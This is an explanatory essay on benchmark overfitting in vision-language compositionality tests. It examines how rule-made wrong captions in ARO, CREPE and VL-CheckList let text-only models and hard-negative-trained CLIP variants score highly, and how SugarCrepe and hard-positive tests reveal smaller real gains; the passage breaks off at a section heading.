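# Benchmark overfitting in tests of compositionality: why gains on one test set fail to carry over to a related one

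## What does a compositionality test measure, and what counts as overfitting to one?

Compositionality is the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and the way they combine. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "A girl in white facing a man in black". If the two colours are swapped, the same nine words describe a different scene. Anyone who knows only which words occur in the caption cannot tell the two scenes apart. Since 2022 researchers have published a series of benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with known answers) to find out whether vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, can make such distinctions.

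Scores on the first of these benchmarks rose quickly once developers began to train for them, but much of the gain did not carry over to later tests of the same ability. This is benchmark overfitting, an improvement that depends on how a benchmark was made and disappears on differently made items that test the same ability. There are similar doubts about text-only language tests and image generation.

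### How a model scores a caption

Most of the early work concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), a second network turns the caption into a vector of the same length, and neither has access to the other's input. The score of a caption T for an image I is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

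score(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Here f and g are the two networks. Given several captions for one image, the highest-scoring caption counts as the model's answer.

In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and computes all N × N scores. The training procedure then adjusts both networks so that each true pair scores higher than the mismatched pairs in its row and column. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, pointed out that the mismatched captions belong to other pictures, and that a batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different arrangement. If one picture shows a horse eating grass and the rest show kitchens and buses, the model can find the right caption from the word "horse" alone, so training doesn't reward it for also working out who is eating what.

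Ordinary image retrieval, the standard test for such models, has the same gap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the 5,000 test images of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, scrambled the words of every caption, and measured how often the top-ranked caption still belonged to the image. CLIP fell from 50.3% to 34.1%, and BLIP, a newer model, from 81.4% to 69.0%. Random guessing would succeed about once in 5,000 tries. They describe most such losses as marginal, which understates CLIP's 16-point drop, though part of the drop may reflect only that scrambled text looks unlike anything in the training data. A model can evidently achieve most of its retrieval accuracy without using word order.

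A later experiment, in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), narrows down where word order is lost. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption for a synthetic scene, such as "orange square and blue triangle", and the same caption with the colours swapped. It chose correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three sets of scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Yet a linear classifier could recover each object's colour from either the image vector or the caption vector alone, so both vectors contain the information but the comparison between them fails to use it.

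### How ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList made their wrong captions

A test item usually has one image, one correct caption and one hard negative, which is a wrong caption that differs slightly from the correct one. The model passes if it scores the correct caption higher, so guessing gives 50%. The word-order items in ARO have five captions and the longer-caption items in CREPE have six, so a score of 40% is below chance on a standard two-caption test but more than twice chance on those CREPE items.

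The format is also used to test current generative models, which produce text instead of the similarity score a dual encoder gives. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) turned each caption into a yes-or-no question about the image and used the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score.

Three large benchmarks from 2022 use hard negatives generated by rule, because hundreds of thousands are too many to write by hand. All three draw on Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which people have labelled the objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

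Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) mainly by swapping words. Their program made the correct caption by filling the template "the [object 1] is [relation] [object 2]" from the labels, and the wrong one by swapping the two objects. They used a similar template to swap two adjectives. They cropped each photograph to the two objects and dropped symmetric relations such as "next to", because both captions would be true. This gave 28,748 attribute items and 23,937 relation items, though 15,482 of the relation items concern only "to the left of" and "to the right of". A separate part of ARO shuffles the words of ordinary captions in four ways.

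*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) changes captions by replacing words, exchanging words and adding negations. Its replacements are antonyms or words of the same general category, taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and a language model picks the most sensible candidates. The larger part of CREPE has only replacements, and its captions are brief Visual Genome descriptions of part of a photograph, some as short as "purple couch". The smaller part adds exchanges and negations. Its captions contain four to twelve objects, attributes and relations in total, and GPT-3 wrote all but the shortest captions. *VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses only replacements, changing one object, attribute or relation at a time.

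| Operation | Correct caption | Wrong caption | Benchmark of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | A red apple is on the table | A green apple is on the table | VL-CheckList |
| Exchange | The horse is eating the grass | The grass is eating the horse | ARO |
| Negate | Tree on a sidewalk next to a meter | There is no tree on a sidewalk next to a meter | CREPE |
| Shuffle | Remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair | Scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair | ARO |

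Rules of this kind produce some faulty captions. Annotators who checked a sample of CREPE's longer captions judged only about 70% of those made by swapping or negation to be wrong about the image. Other captions are wrong in a way no person would write, such as "Sheep is hardwood", which Hsieh and colleagues found in VL-CheckList.

The operations also test different things. A model can reject the green apple by recognising that the picture does not contain one, almost regardless of how the sentence is arranged. This does not work on an exchange item, because both captions contain the same words. To measure how much of a replacement test is plain recognition, Gandhi and colleagues tried each replacement both in a full caption and in a short sentence about a single thing, such as whether the image contains a sofa. The original CLIP got 69.5% of the short comparisons right, compared with about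 94% for people, and its accuracy was only about 2% lower on full captions. Most of its errors on such items are therefore failures to recognise one object, attribute or relation. A single accuracy for whole captions does not distinguish these errors from failures to combine objects, attributes and relations.

### Three ways a score can mislead

When a model's score rises after retraining, the most obvious reason to distrust the gain is leakage, meaning that the training data contained the test items or close copies of them. Developers search for these copies and delete them, but a search for matching strings misses paraphrased items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of the problem.

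Selection can also inflate a score. Developers often train many variants of a model and publish the one that does best on a given test set, and some of its lead is luck. If a hundred variants all have a true accuracy of 60%, their scores on a 400-item test will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the best will land near 66%. With 24,000 items, the best will gain less than one point by chance. Luck can therefore badly distort scores on a small benchmark, but it cannot produce a double-digit gain on one the size of ARO.

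Most disputes over compositionality scores are about one possible cause, a shared construction rule. In these cases, the training data and the test have no items in common, but the same rule produced both.

An invented case shows why deleting duplicates does not help. A benchmark pairs each picture with a correct caption, like "a red cup left of a blue ball", and a wrong one that swaps the colours. A developer generates training data from the same template, but with different pictures and objects, such as green shoes and yellow lamps. A search for duplicates finds none, whether it compares strings, images or meanings. But a model can answer every training item correctly with a narrow trick, matching the second word of the caption to the colour on the left side of the picture. A model that has learned this trick will score close to 100% on the benchmark and on any fresh items the builders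 generate from the template. If the same picture is captioned "a blue ball right of a red cup", which is no harder to understand, the trick picks the wrong caption every time, because the second word is "blue" and the object on the left is red.

Real models show something close to this. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the unseen half. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score, so familiarity with the topic alone does not explain the gain. The model did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but it scores close to guessing on those, so a modest real improvement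 might not have registered. The effect was smaller on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where training on exact copies of one half raised accuracy on the other half by 6.5 points. A developer who had removed every copy of the unseen MuSR problems from the training data would still have reported an inflated score.

It is still legitimate to train for a task. If practice on one template taught a model to bind colours to objects in any sentence, the gain would not be overfitting. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, describes two problems with interpreting results. When training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an improvement may only reflect reuse of the template. When training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement is little evidence of whether the agent can learn. Whether a gain counts as overfitting thus depends on the ability claimed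 for the model, and on whether the gain persists when the test is constructed differently but requires the same ability.

### An earlier case: guessing the label from half the question

Language researchers had run into shared construction four years before ARO. In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or neither. The two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, came from crowd workers who read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 52 to 54%, compared with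 about 35% for the most common label.

The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradicting hypothesis denies that she is taking money, and the neutral one adds that she sells them to support her family. Across SNLI, words like "nobody" and "no" are associated with contradiction, added reasons are associated with neutral, and short hypotheses tend to follow from the premise. Even "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the original photographs show dogs. Such a regularity is an artifact, which is a feature of the test items that lets a classifier predict the answer without the ability being tested. Each item can be sound on its own, because the problem is how the features are distributed across the labels. Because workers wrote both the training and the test hypotheses under the same instructions,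 a classifier can learn their habits from the training set and use them to raise its score on the test set.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model scored higher than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and on one of those six it also beat the best published result for systems that were given both sentences. Poliak and colleagues urged builders of new datasets to report this baseline routinely. Its counterpart in image-text testing is the blind baseline, a model that answers from the captions alone.

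Models that read both the premise and the hypothesis seem to have relied on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues retested three strong ones, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap could be because the remaining items are harder. Deleting the items that contain these clues doesn't fix the data, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a clue to the other two labels.

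Later datasets have had mixed results. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019). But in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written, so having a language model write the hypotheses can strengthen the habits.

ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList had the same weakness, and blind models outscored CLIP on nearly all their tasks. But a blind baseline can reveal only shortcuts in the text. In the invented example of the cup and the ball, neither caption sounds more natural, so a blind model would score 50%, while the model that matches the second word to the left side of the picture would still score near 100%.

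## Why did training on altered captions help so much on ARO and so little on SugarCrepe?

CLIP may ignore word order because its training batches seldom contain two captions with the same words in a different order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who introduced ARO, therefore generated such captions with a program and retrained CLIP on them. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 40 points higher than CLIP on one part of ARO, and many later attempts to improve compositionality also used this method, called hard-negative training. A year after ARO, Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on SugarCrepe, their new benchmark with more natural wrong captions, and found gains of only a few points.

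### How NegCLIP changes CLIP's training

In an ordinary batch CLIP scores N images against N captions. Write s(j, k) for the cosine similarity of image j and caption k, divided by a number called the temperature, which CLIP also learns. The loss for image j, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss(j) = −log [ exp s(j, j) / (exp s(j, 1) + … + exp s(j, N)) ]

The fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero when the correct caption scores far above the rest. A second loss compares each caption with the N images in the same way.

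Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed the batch in two ways. First, they added altered COCO captions, made by a grammar-analysis program that swapped two elements of the same kind, such as two nouns, two adjectives or two verb phrases. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" became "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". Each caption had up to five altered versions, and each pass through the data used one at random. They dropped captions with nothing to swap. Second, for each image, they added one of the three most similar images in COCO, along with its caption and altered caption, so that the model had to tell similar scenes apart.

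The model now has to pick the right caption for each image from 2N captions instead of N, because the sum in the denominator includes the altered captions. The second loss still covers only the original captions, since no image matches an altered one.

The effect is easiest to see once the captions of other images score too low to matter. The loss for an image is then roughly

loss ≈ log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

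where s⁺ is the score of the correct caption and s⁻ the score of its altered version. A model that ignores word order gives both the same score, so its loss is stuck at log 2, about 0.69, however well it recognises horses and zebras. To get below that it has to score the altered caption lower.

It can do so by comparing the caption with the picture and working out who is eating what. But it can also do so without the picture. Scale the vectors to length 1 and split the image vector f(I) into m, the average of all image vectors, and d(I), whatever is particular to this image. Then

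f(I) · g(T) = m · g(T) + d(I) · g(T)

The first term is the same for every image, so it scores the caption alone. If the text network learns to make that term low for captions that read like the output of a word-swapping program, the loss falls for all images at once. This would not work in ordinary CLIP training, because each caption is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for all the others, but in NegCLIP's training an altered caption is never the right answer. Detecting odd captions therefore lowers the loss as much as understanding does, and it will also raise scores on a test whose wrong captions are equally odd.

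### What NegCLIP gained on ARO

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on COCO with hard negatives for five passes through the data. As a control, they trained the same starting model in the same way but without the hard negatives. All figures are percentages.

| Part of ARO | Guessing | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
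| Word order, COCO captions | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |

The paper's text measures the gain on relations from the control (63% to 81%), but the other three gains from the original CLIP. Compared with the control in every case, NegCLIP gained 18 points on relations, 6 on attributes, and 50 and 41 on the two word-order tests. It lost little accuracy on other tasks. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, its accuracy fell from 75% to 72%, and the control also lost a point.

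NegCLIP's 81% for relations is an average in which each of ARO's 48 relations counts equally, and its accuracy varied widely among them. On "wearing" it got 99% right, compared with 47% for CLIP and 88% for the control. On "to the left of" and "to the right of" it scored 50%, the same as guessing. These two relations make up almost two thirds of the items, so NegCLIP's score would be only a little over 60% if every item counted equally. A swapped "wearing" caption might describe a shirt wearing a man, which can be rejected without seeing the photograph. But "the bed is to the left of the lamp" makes as much sense as "the lamp is to the left of the bed", so the photograph is needed to choose between them.

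Stronger evidence comes from pairs of opposite relations, where NegCLIP improved on CLIP for one relation and got worse for the other. Its score rose from 54% to 75% on "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". It rose from 52% to 86% on "on" but fell from 64% to 43% on "under", and it rose on "above" but fell on "below". A model that had learned what these words mean should improve on both relations in a pair. A habit of preferring captions that name the object in front or on top first, whatever the relation, would produce the pattern seen here. The control's scores moved in the same directions, mostly by smaller amounts, so part of the habit may come from how people write COCO captions. These figures alone can't prove that NegCLIP has this habit, but they are hard to reconcile with a general understanding of relations.

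### Models that never saw the image

Hsieh and colleagues tested how well models could pick the correct caption from the text alone. They used two existing language models, Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and another that rates whether a sentence is grammatical. Each chose the caption it rated higher, without seeing the image. On nine of ten tasks from ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, the better of the two beat all 17 pretrained CLIP models tested.

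Vera beat the best CLIP model by a wide margin on ARO's attributes, 82.6% to 63.4%, and the grammar model did the same on ARO's shuffled COCO captions, 74.3% to 44.9%. CLIP models did better only on the object part of VL-CheckList, where they reached 87.9% and Vera 82.5%. That part replaces one object with another, which CLIP is good at spotting, and the new caption often still makes sense, so Vera is less likely to reject it.

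The wrong captions explain the result, because a model can usually reject them by preferring normal English. The correct captions come from people describing real photographs, whereas ARO's wrong captions include "A gray bathtub is looking at a white cat" and "Books the looking at people are". CREPE's include "Ground in a basket on the flowers" and "Right has word another word. There is a words.", and VL-CheckList's include "Empty zebras" and "The bush speaking in the garden".

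Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, put this in terms of probability. They scored a caption T for an image I by the probability that a captioning model would write T when shown I. By Bayes' rule,

log P(T | I) = log P(I | T) + log P(T) − log P(I)

When a model compares two captions for one image, the last term cancels, so the difference between their scores has two parts. The visual part depends on how well each caption fits the picture, and the language part depends only on how common each caption is. On ARO, both parts usually favour the correct caption. BLIP, used as a captioning model, got nearly everything right on ARO with no special training, but its separate matching scores, the kind Yuksekgonul and colleagues had tested, were poor on most of the benchmark.

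When a test's wrong captions sound natural, the language part, P(T), can favor them over the correct ones. Lin and colleagues give a SugarCrepe item whose correct caption is "people are posing in a kitchen" and whose wrong caption has "cooking" instead. Cooking is more common in a kitchen than posing, so a model that relies on language picks the wrong caption. Their correction divides P(T | I) by P(T)^α, where α ranges from 0, which keeps the language part, to 1, which removes it.

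Hsieh and colleagues compared only pretrained models, so their results show that text-only cues were enough to beat CLIP, but not that NegCLIP used them. NegCLIP also scored 86% and 91% on word order, above the grammar model's 74% and 76%, so one could argue that it had learned something more. But Lin and colleagues found that a language model without the image could often pick the correct caption from ARO's shuffled Flickr30k captions, and concluded that methods that ignore the image can largely solve ARO. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-2, a 2019 language model about the same size as the vision-language models, beat them on ARO's relations. High ARO scores, including NegCLIP's, are therefore weak evidence that a model used the image.

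### How SugarCrepe made its captions more natural

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe from COCO images and their human-written captions. They made the wrong captions in three stages.

First, ChatGPT rewrote each caption. To replace something, it located the objects, attributes or relations in the sentence, proposed a substitute for one of them, and wrote out the new sentence. Its instructions were to describe a scene as different as possible from the original, in fluent English that made sense. Before swapping two things, it had to say whether a sensible swap existed. A third operation added an object or an attribute, as in "A teddy bear and a stuffed fish and a robot toy". Hsieh and colleagues left out shuffling, because it almost never gives natural text, and negation, because a model could pick out the altered caption just from the word "no" or "not".

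Their examples show the difference in quality. In a caption about two adult bears play-fighting in the water, the old replacement rule changed the water to "the soda", while ChatGPT changed the bears to a flock of ducks. In a caption about a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the old swap rule put the fence standing behind the woman, while ChatGPT put the elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman.

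In the second stage, people compared the new captions with the images and removed those that were still true. For example, if "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl sitting on a sofa", the new caption may still be true.

The third stage removed what was left of the two known cues. For each candidate item, Hsieh and colleagues computed two gaps:

g₁ = Vera's rating of the correct caption − Vera's rating of the wrong one

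g₂ = the grammar model's rating of the correct caption − its rating of the wrong one

Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item can be plotted as a point in a square. SugarCrepe divided the square into 100 × 100 cells and paired each cell with the one directly opposite it across the centre. It then deleted items at random from the fuller cell of each pair until both held the same number. Suppose 300 items fall in a cell where both models score the correct caption higher by a certain amount, and 100 fall in the opposite cell, where both score the wrong caption higher by the same amount. The procedure keeps the 100 and a random 100 of the 300.

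After this, each model rates the wrong caption higher as often as the correct one, so it scores at chance. On the 7,512 items that remained, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on each type of item and the grammar model scored 50%. Because the cells balance in both dimensions at once, any weighted sum of the two ratings also scores about 50%.

The balance does not extend to other text-only models, because the procedure evens out only the two gaps it computes and leaves every other difference between the captions unchanged. For example, adding an object or attribute makes a caption longer, and people wrote the correct captions while ChatGPT wrote all the wrong ones. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that other artifacts might remain.

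### Stronger blind models on SugarCrepe

Two years later Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found some of them. They first used the language model LLaMA2-13B to pick the more probable caption. A caption's log-probability is a sum with one term per token (a word or piece of a word), and no term is above zero, so longer captions tend to have lower totals. Picking the caption with the higher total gave the right answer on 92.0% of the added-object items. Dividing each total by the caption's length lowered the score on the same items to 16.3%, so most of the 92.0% came from favoring the shorter caption.

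Their second blind model was a small image-captioning network that received only the captions at test time. After training on web images and captions, it averaged 79.0% over SugarCrepe's seven types of item, while CLIP averaged 72.9%. Further training on COCO raised the average to 82.4%. The model reached 98 to 99% on items where the wrong caption added an object or attribute. It did worse than CLIP only where the wrong caption replaced an object or attribute.

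They also tested the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used for filtering, and it scored 52.7% on average. Two models from the same family, which differed only in their training task, scored about 68%, and the language model Flan-T5-XL scored 79.5%. Filtering against one model evidently did little to protect the benchmark even from closely related models.

Not every blind model does well, however. LLaMA with the length correction averaged 52.5%, barely better than guessing, and scored 43.2% on replaced objects, worse than guessing. This fits the example of the people posing in the kitchen, where the wrong caption is generally more plausible. The remaining cues seem more specific, namely caption length and the style of people who describe photographs. A captioning network has learned that style, and training on COCO captions teaches it the exact style of SugarCrepe's correct answers.

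This affects how to read high scores from captioning models that do see the image. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), a small captioning model beat the best contrastive model then tested on SugarCrepe on every type of item except replaced objects. Learning to write captions may teach composition better than learning to match them, but these scores are less convincing evidence of this than they seemed, because the blind captioner of Udandarao and colleagues is also weak on replaced objects and beats CLIP on five of the seven types without any image.

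SugarCrepe has some artifacts, but it lacks the ones that made ARO so easy, so it still helps show what models learned from hard-negative training.

### The re-evaluation

To compare the old and new wrong captions fairly, Hsieh and colleagues built a set of old-style items from COCO, which was also the source for SugarCrepe. They applied CREPE's rules for replacing, swapping and negating to the COCO captions, and added the shuffled captions released with ARO. Every item in both sets had one correct and one wrong caption. The correct captions came from the same people describing the same kind of photograph, so the sets differed mainly in how the wrong captions were made.

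They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with one kind of rule-made hard negative at a time and compared each model with a control fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives. Each cell of the table gives the control's accuracy first, then the accuracy of the model trained with hard negatives.

| Hard negatives in training | Same operation, old rules | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
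| Swap | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| Negate | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 (added concepts) |

For replacement and swapping, the gain on SugarCrepe is only about a fifth of the gain on the old items. The swap row is the clearest case because the control starts from nearly the same accuracy on both sets, so a lack of room to improve can't fully explain the smaller gain on SugarCrepe. People score 99.5% on SugarCrepe's swaps, 23 points above the best of these models.

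The negation row compares two different operations, because SugarCrepe has no negated captions and its nearest equivalent is the added-concept items. A lack of improvement there might only mean that practice with negation does not help with added concepts. But the 99.5% score on the old negated items is itself suspicious. In the training data, captions with "no" or "not" inserted were always wrong, so the model only had to detect those words. The same model improved by about 1 point or less on the old replaced, swapped and shuffled items, which suggests that it had learned little else.

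On each of the old tests, the model trained with the operation used to create that test gained the most. On negated captions, for example, negation training added 38 points, replacement training 24 and swap training 16. This is what one would expect if models learn the marks that a particular rule leaves in captions.

However, the matching operation explains only part of the gain. The model trained only on replaced words improved by 21 points on the old swapped captions and 25 points on the old shuffled ones, but by only 4 points on SugarCrepe's swaps. Without the SugarCrepe result, the first two gains would look like real generalisation from one kind of error to others. Instead, most of what the model learned from replacement applied to other rule-made captions and not to natural ones. All the old rules tend to produce odd sentences, so a general sensitivity to odd sentences would explain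 both the large gains and the small one.

Training from scratch on COCO gave similar results. Swap training raised accuracy on the old swapped captions from 60.0% to 92.3%, but on SugarCrepe's swaps only from 60.3% to 68.4%. Hard negatives still brought gains of 5 to 8 points on the new items, and Hsieh and colleagues claimed only that the earlier benchmarks had greatly overstated the benefit.

The SugarCrepe paper attributes the difference to artifacts that the models had learned to exploit. Its experiment can't fully isolate that cause, because ChatGPT's captions differ from the older ones in more than plausibility. ChatGPT also chose different words to replace and moved longer phrases around. A stricter test would remove only the artifacts from one set of captions. Still, the older items could be solved from the text, the training loss rewarded solving them that way, and the gains were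 smaller on captions without the artifacts. Artifacts explain all of this, and I know of no other explanation that does so as simply.

### CE-CLIP and its 12 points

*Contrasting intra-modal and ranking cross-modal hard negatives* (Zhang, Awal and Agrawal, 2023) provides the main counterevidence. Its model, CE-CLIP, scored 85.2% on SugarCrepe, a reported gain of 12.1 points. If hard negatives produced that gain on a test designed to avoid the old artifacts, pessimism about them would seem premature.

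CE-CLIP keeps NegCLIP's loss but uses four altered versions of each caption instead of one. One version swaps two nouns. For the other three, a program hides an adjective, a verb or a noun, and the language model RoBERTa fills the gap with another word, so "wooden chair" might become "plastic chair". The captions RoBERTa fills in usually read better than the swapped ones.

Zhang and colleagues then added two further losses. The first pushes the vector of the correct caption away from the vectors of its altered versions, and does not involve the image at all. The second requires the correct caption to beat each altered one by a margin:

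loss = max(0, s(I, altered) − s(I, correct) + margin)

The loss is zero once the difference exceeds the margin. The margin rises as the model improves, because it equals the average difference at the previous training step, up to a fixed limit. Each kind of alteration has its own margin, and the one for swapped nouns rose sharply early in training. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to errors of meaning and grammar in the swapped captions, which made them easy to reject. Hsieh and colleagues had found the same weakness in the tests.

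The 12.1-point gain is measured against the original CLIP, which scored 73.1%. Zhang and colleagues also report a CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without their method, which scored 77.2%, and the gain over that control is 8.0 points. This is still more than most of the fine-tuning gains in the re-evaluation, though the figures are not directly comparable. NegCLIP averages about 82.5% on the same seven types of item, so the improvement over it is under 3 points.

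The breakdown by type matters more than the average. The last column of the table below shows results for the captioning network that Udandarao and colleagues trained further on COCO and tested without images.

| SugarCrepe items | CLIP | NegCLIP | CE-CLIP | Blind captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 90.9 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Replace attribute | 80.0 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| Replace relation | 69.2 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
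| Swap object | 61.4 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 74.4 |
| Swap attribute | 64.0 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Add object | 77.2 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 |
| Add attribute | 68.2 | 82.8 | 93.4 | 99.3 |

CE-CLIP's largest gains over CLIP, 15 and 25 points, are on the added-concept items, although none of its four alterations adds anything to a caption. A blind model can also answer these items almost perfectly. On swaps, the items that depend most on composition, CE-CLIP averages 74.9% and NegCLIP 75.3%, so the extra losses brought no overall improvement there. The blind captioner scores higher than CE-CLIP on both kinds of swap.

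Across the seven types, CE-CLIP tends to have gained most where the blind captioner does best. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are few types and CLIP had little room to improve on replaced objects, where the blind captioner is weakest. It also doesn't mean that CE-CLIP ignores the image, since on replaced objects and attributes it scores far above any text-only result and a few points above CLIP. But a high average on SugarCrepe isn't enough to determine how much of the gain came from better use of the image.

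SugarCrepe also suits NegCLIP and CE-CLIP because its correct captions come from COCO, and both models trained on COCO captions. On VL-CheckList, which draws on other datasets, CE-CLIP gained 5.9 points over CLIP, about half its gain on SugarCrepe. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the gain was smaller because the data was unfamiliar. A version they trained on a wider mix of data, including Visual Genome, gained 9.2 points on VL-CheckList. Since Visual Genome is one of VL-CheckList's sources, familiarity may explain part of that improvement too.

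Later work also builds on the same generated captions. *Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds hard negatives for the image network too. It takes the difference between the vectors of the altered and original captions and adds it to the image vector. The result stands in for a wrong image, so no new picture is needed. The model beat CE-CLIP by less than a point on both the relation and attribute tests in ARO. Any peculiarity of the altered captions would carry over into these image vectors, so the method offers no obvious protection against the original problem.

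A model could also do well on both ARO and SugarCrepe by learning to score edited captions lower. Both benchmarks pair an original caption with an edited one, and the edited one is always wrong. Neither includes hard positives, which are captions edited just as slightly that still describe the image correctly, so neither can rule out this shortcut.

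## Did the trained models learn meaning, or learn to spot an edited caption?

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* that hard-negative training teaches models to give any edited caption a lower score, whether or not the edit changes its meaning. They tested this with hard positives, which are captions edited without changing their meaning.

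### Why an edit detector passes the older tests

In hard-negative training, every edit to a caption makes it false. The training data never includes "a brown dog grasping a frisbee" as a good alternative to "a brown dog holding a frisbee", so it can't teach the model which edits change the meaning. Rejecting every edited caption, which Kamath and colleagues call perturbation detection, fits the data as well as understanding the captions does.

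A small calculation shows why a test made only of hard negatives can't expose the shortcut. Take a model's old score s(I, T) and subtract a fixed penalty λ from every edited caption:

new score = s(I, T) − λ · e(T)

Suppose training only subtracts λe(T) from each caption's score, where e(T) is 1 for an edited caption and 0 for an original. The original's lead over a hard negative then grows by λ. If λ is large enough, the original always scores higher, although the model has learned nothing new about pictures. But a hard positive and a hard negative are both edited, so both lose λ and the gap between them stays the same. Comparing a hard positive with a hard negative therefore shows whether the model has learned anything beyond detecting edits.

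Real models can only approximate e(T). A dual encoder processes one caption at a time and has no original to compare it with, so it has to rely on traces of editing, such as ungrammatical or absurd sentences and perhaps unusual words in sensible captions.

### A test with two correct captions

Kamath and colleagues took 56,191 items from two older benchmarks and added a hard positive, an edited caption that is still true, to each. The resulting set has 112,382 edited captions, half of them true and half false.

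| Edit | Correct caption | Hard positive | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a relation | cutting board next to pan | cutting board near pan | cutting board far from pan |
| Replace an attribute | red glove | crimson glove | blue glove |
| Swap | the crouched cat and the open door | the open door and the crouched cat | the open cat and the crouched door |

The 28,748 swap items come from ARO's attribute test. Their hard positives reverse the order of the two phrases but keep each adjective with its noun. The 27,443 replacement items come from VL-CheckList. For these, Kamath and colleagues took the ten most common words in each category, such as colours or spatial relations, and wrote one fixed synonym for each word. They dropped words that had no good synonym, including all the words for materials.

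A model passes an item only if both correct captions score higher than the hard negative. The share of items it passes is its augmented accuracy. Brittleness is the share of items on which one correct caption scores above the hard negative and the other below it. Write c for the original caption, p for the hard positive and n for the hard negative. There are six possible orders, from highest score to lowest:

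- c p n and p c n count towards augmented accuracy.
- c n p and p n c count towards brittleness.
- n c p and n p c count towards neither.

If scores are random, all six orders are equally likely, so chance is two in six, or 33.3%, for both measures. Ordinary accuracy requires only that c score higher than n, which happens in three of the six orders. Adding hard positives therefore lowers a guessing model's accuracy from 50% to 33.3%, so a drop of that size is not evidence of a shortcut. Low brittleness can also mislead, because a model that always ranks the wrong caption highest has a brittleness of zero.

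One photograph of brown grass shows how the measures differ. The middle column comes from a model trained with DAC (Dense and Aligned Captions), which combines hard negatives with extra machine-written captions.

| Caption | CLIP | DAC | Trained on both kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass (hard negative) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass (hard positive) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

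CLIP scores the false caption, "blue", above the true one, "brown", and fails the ordinary test. The DAC model scores "brown" above "blue" and passes, so an older benchmark would record an improvement. But it scores "chestnut" lowest, although that caption is also true. Both models count as brittle on this item, in opposite directions. Only the last model scores both true captions above the false one.

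### Results on replaced words

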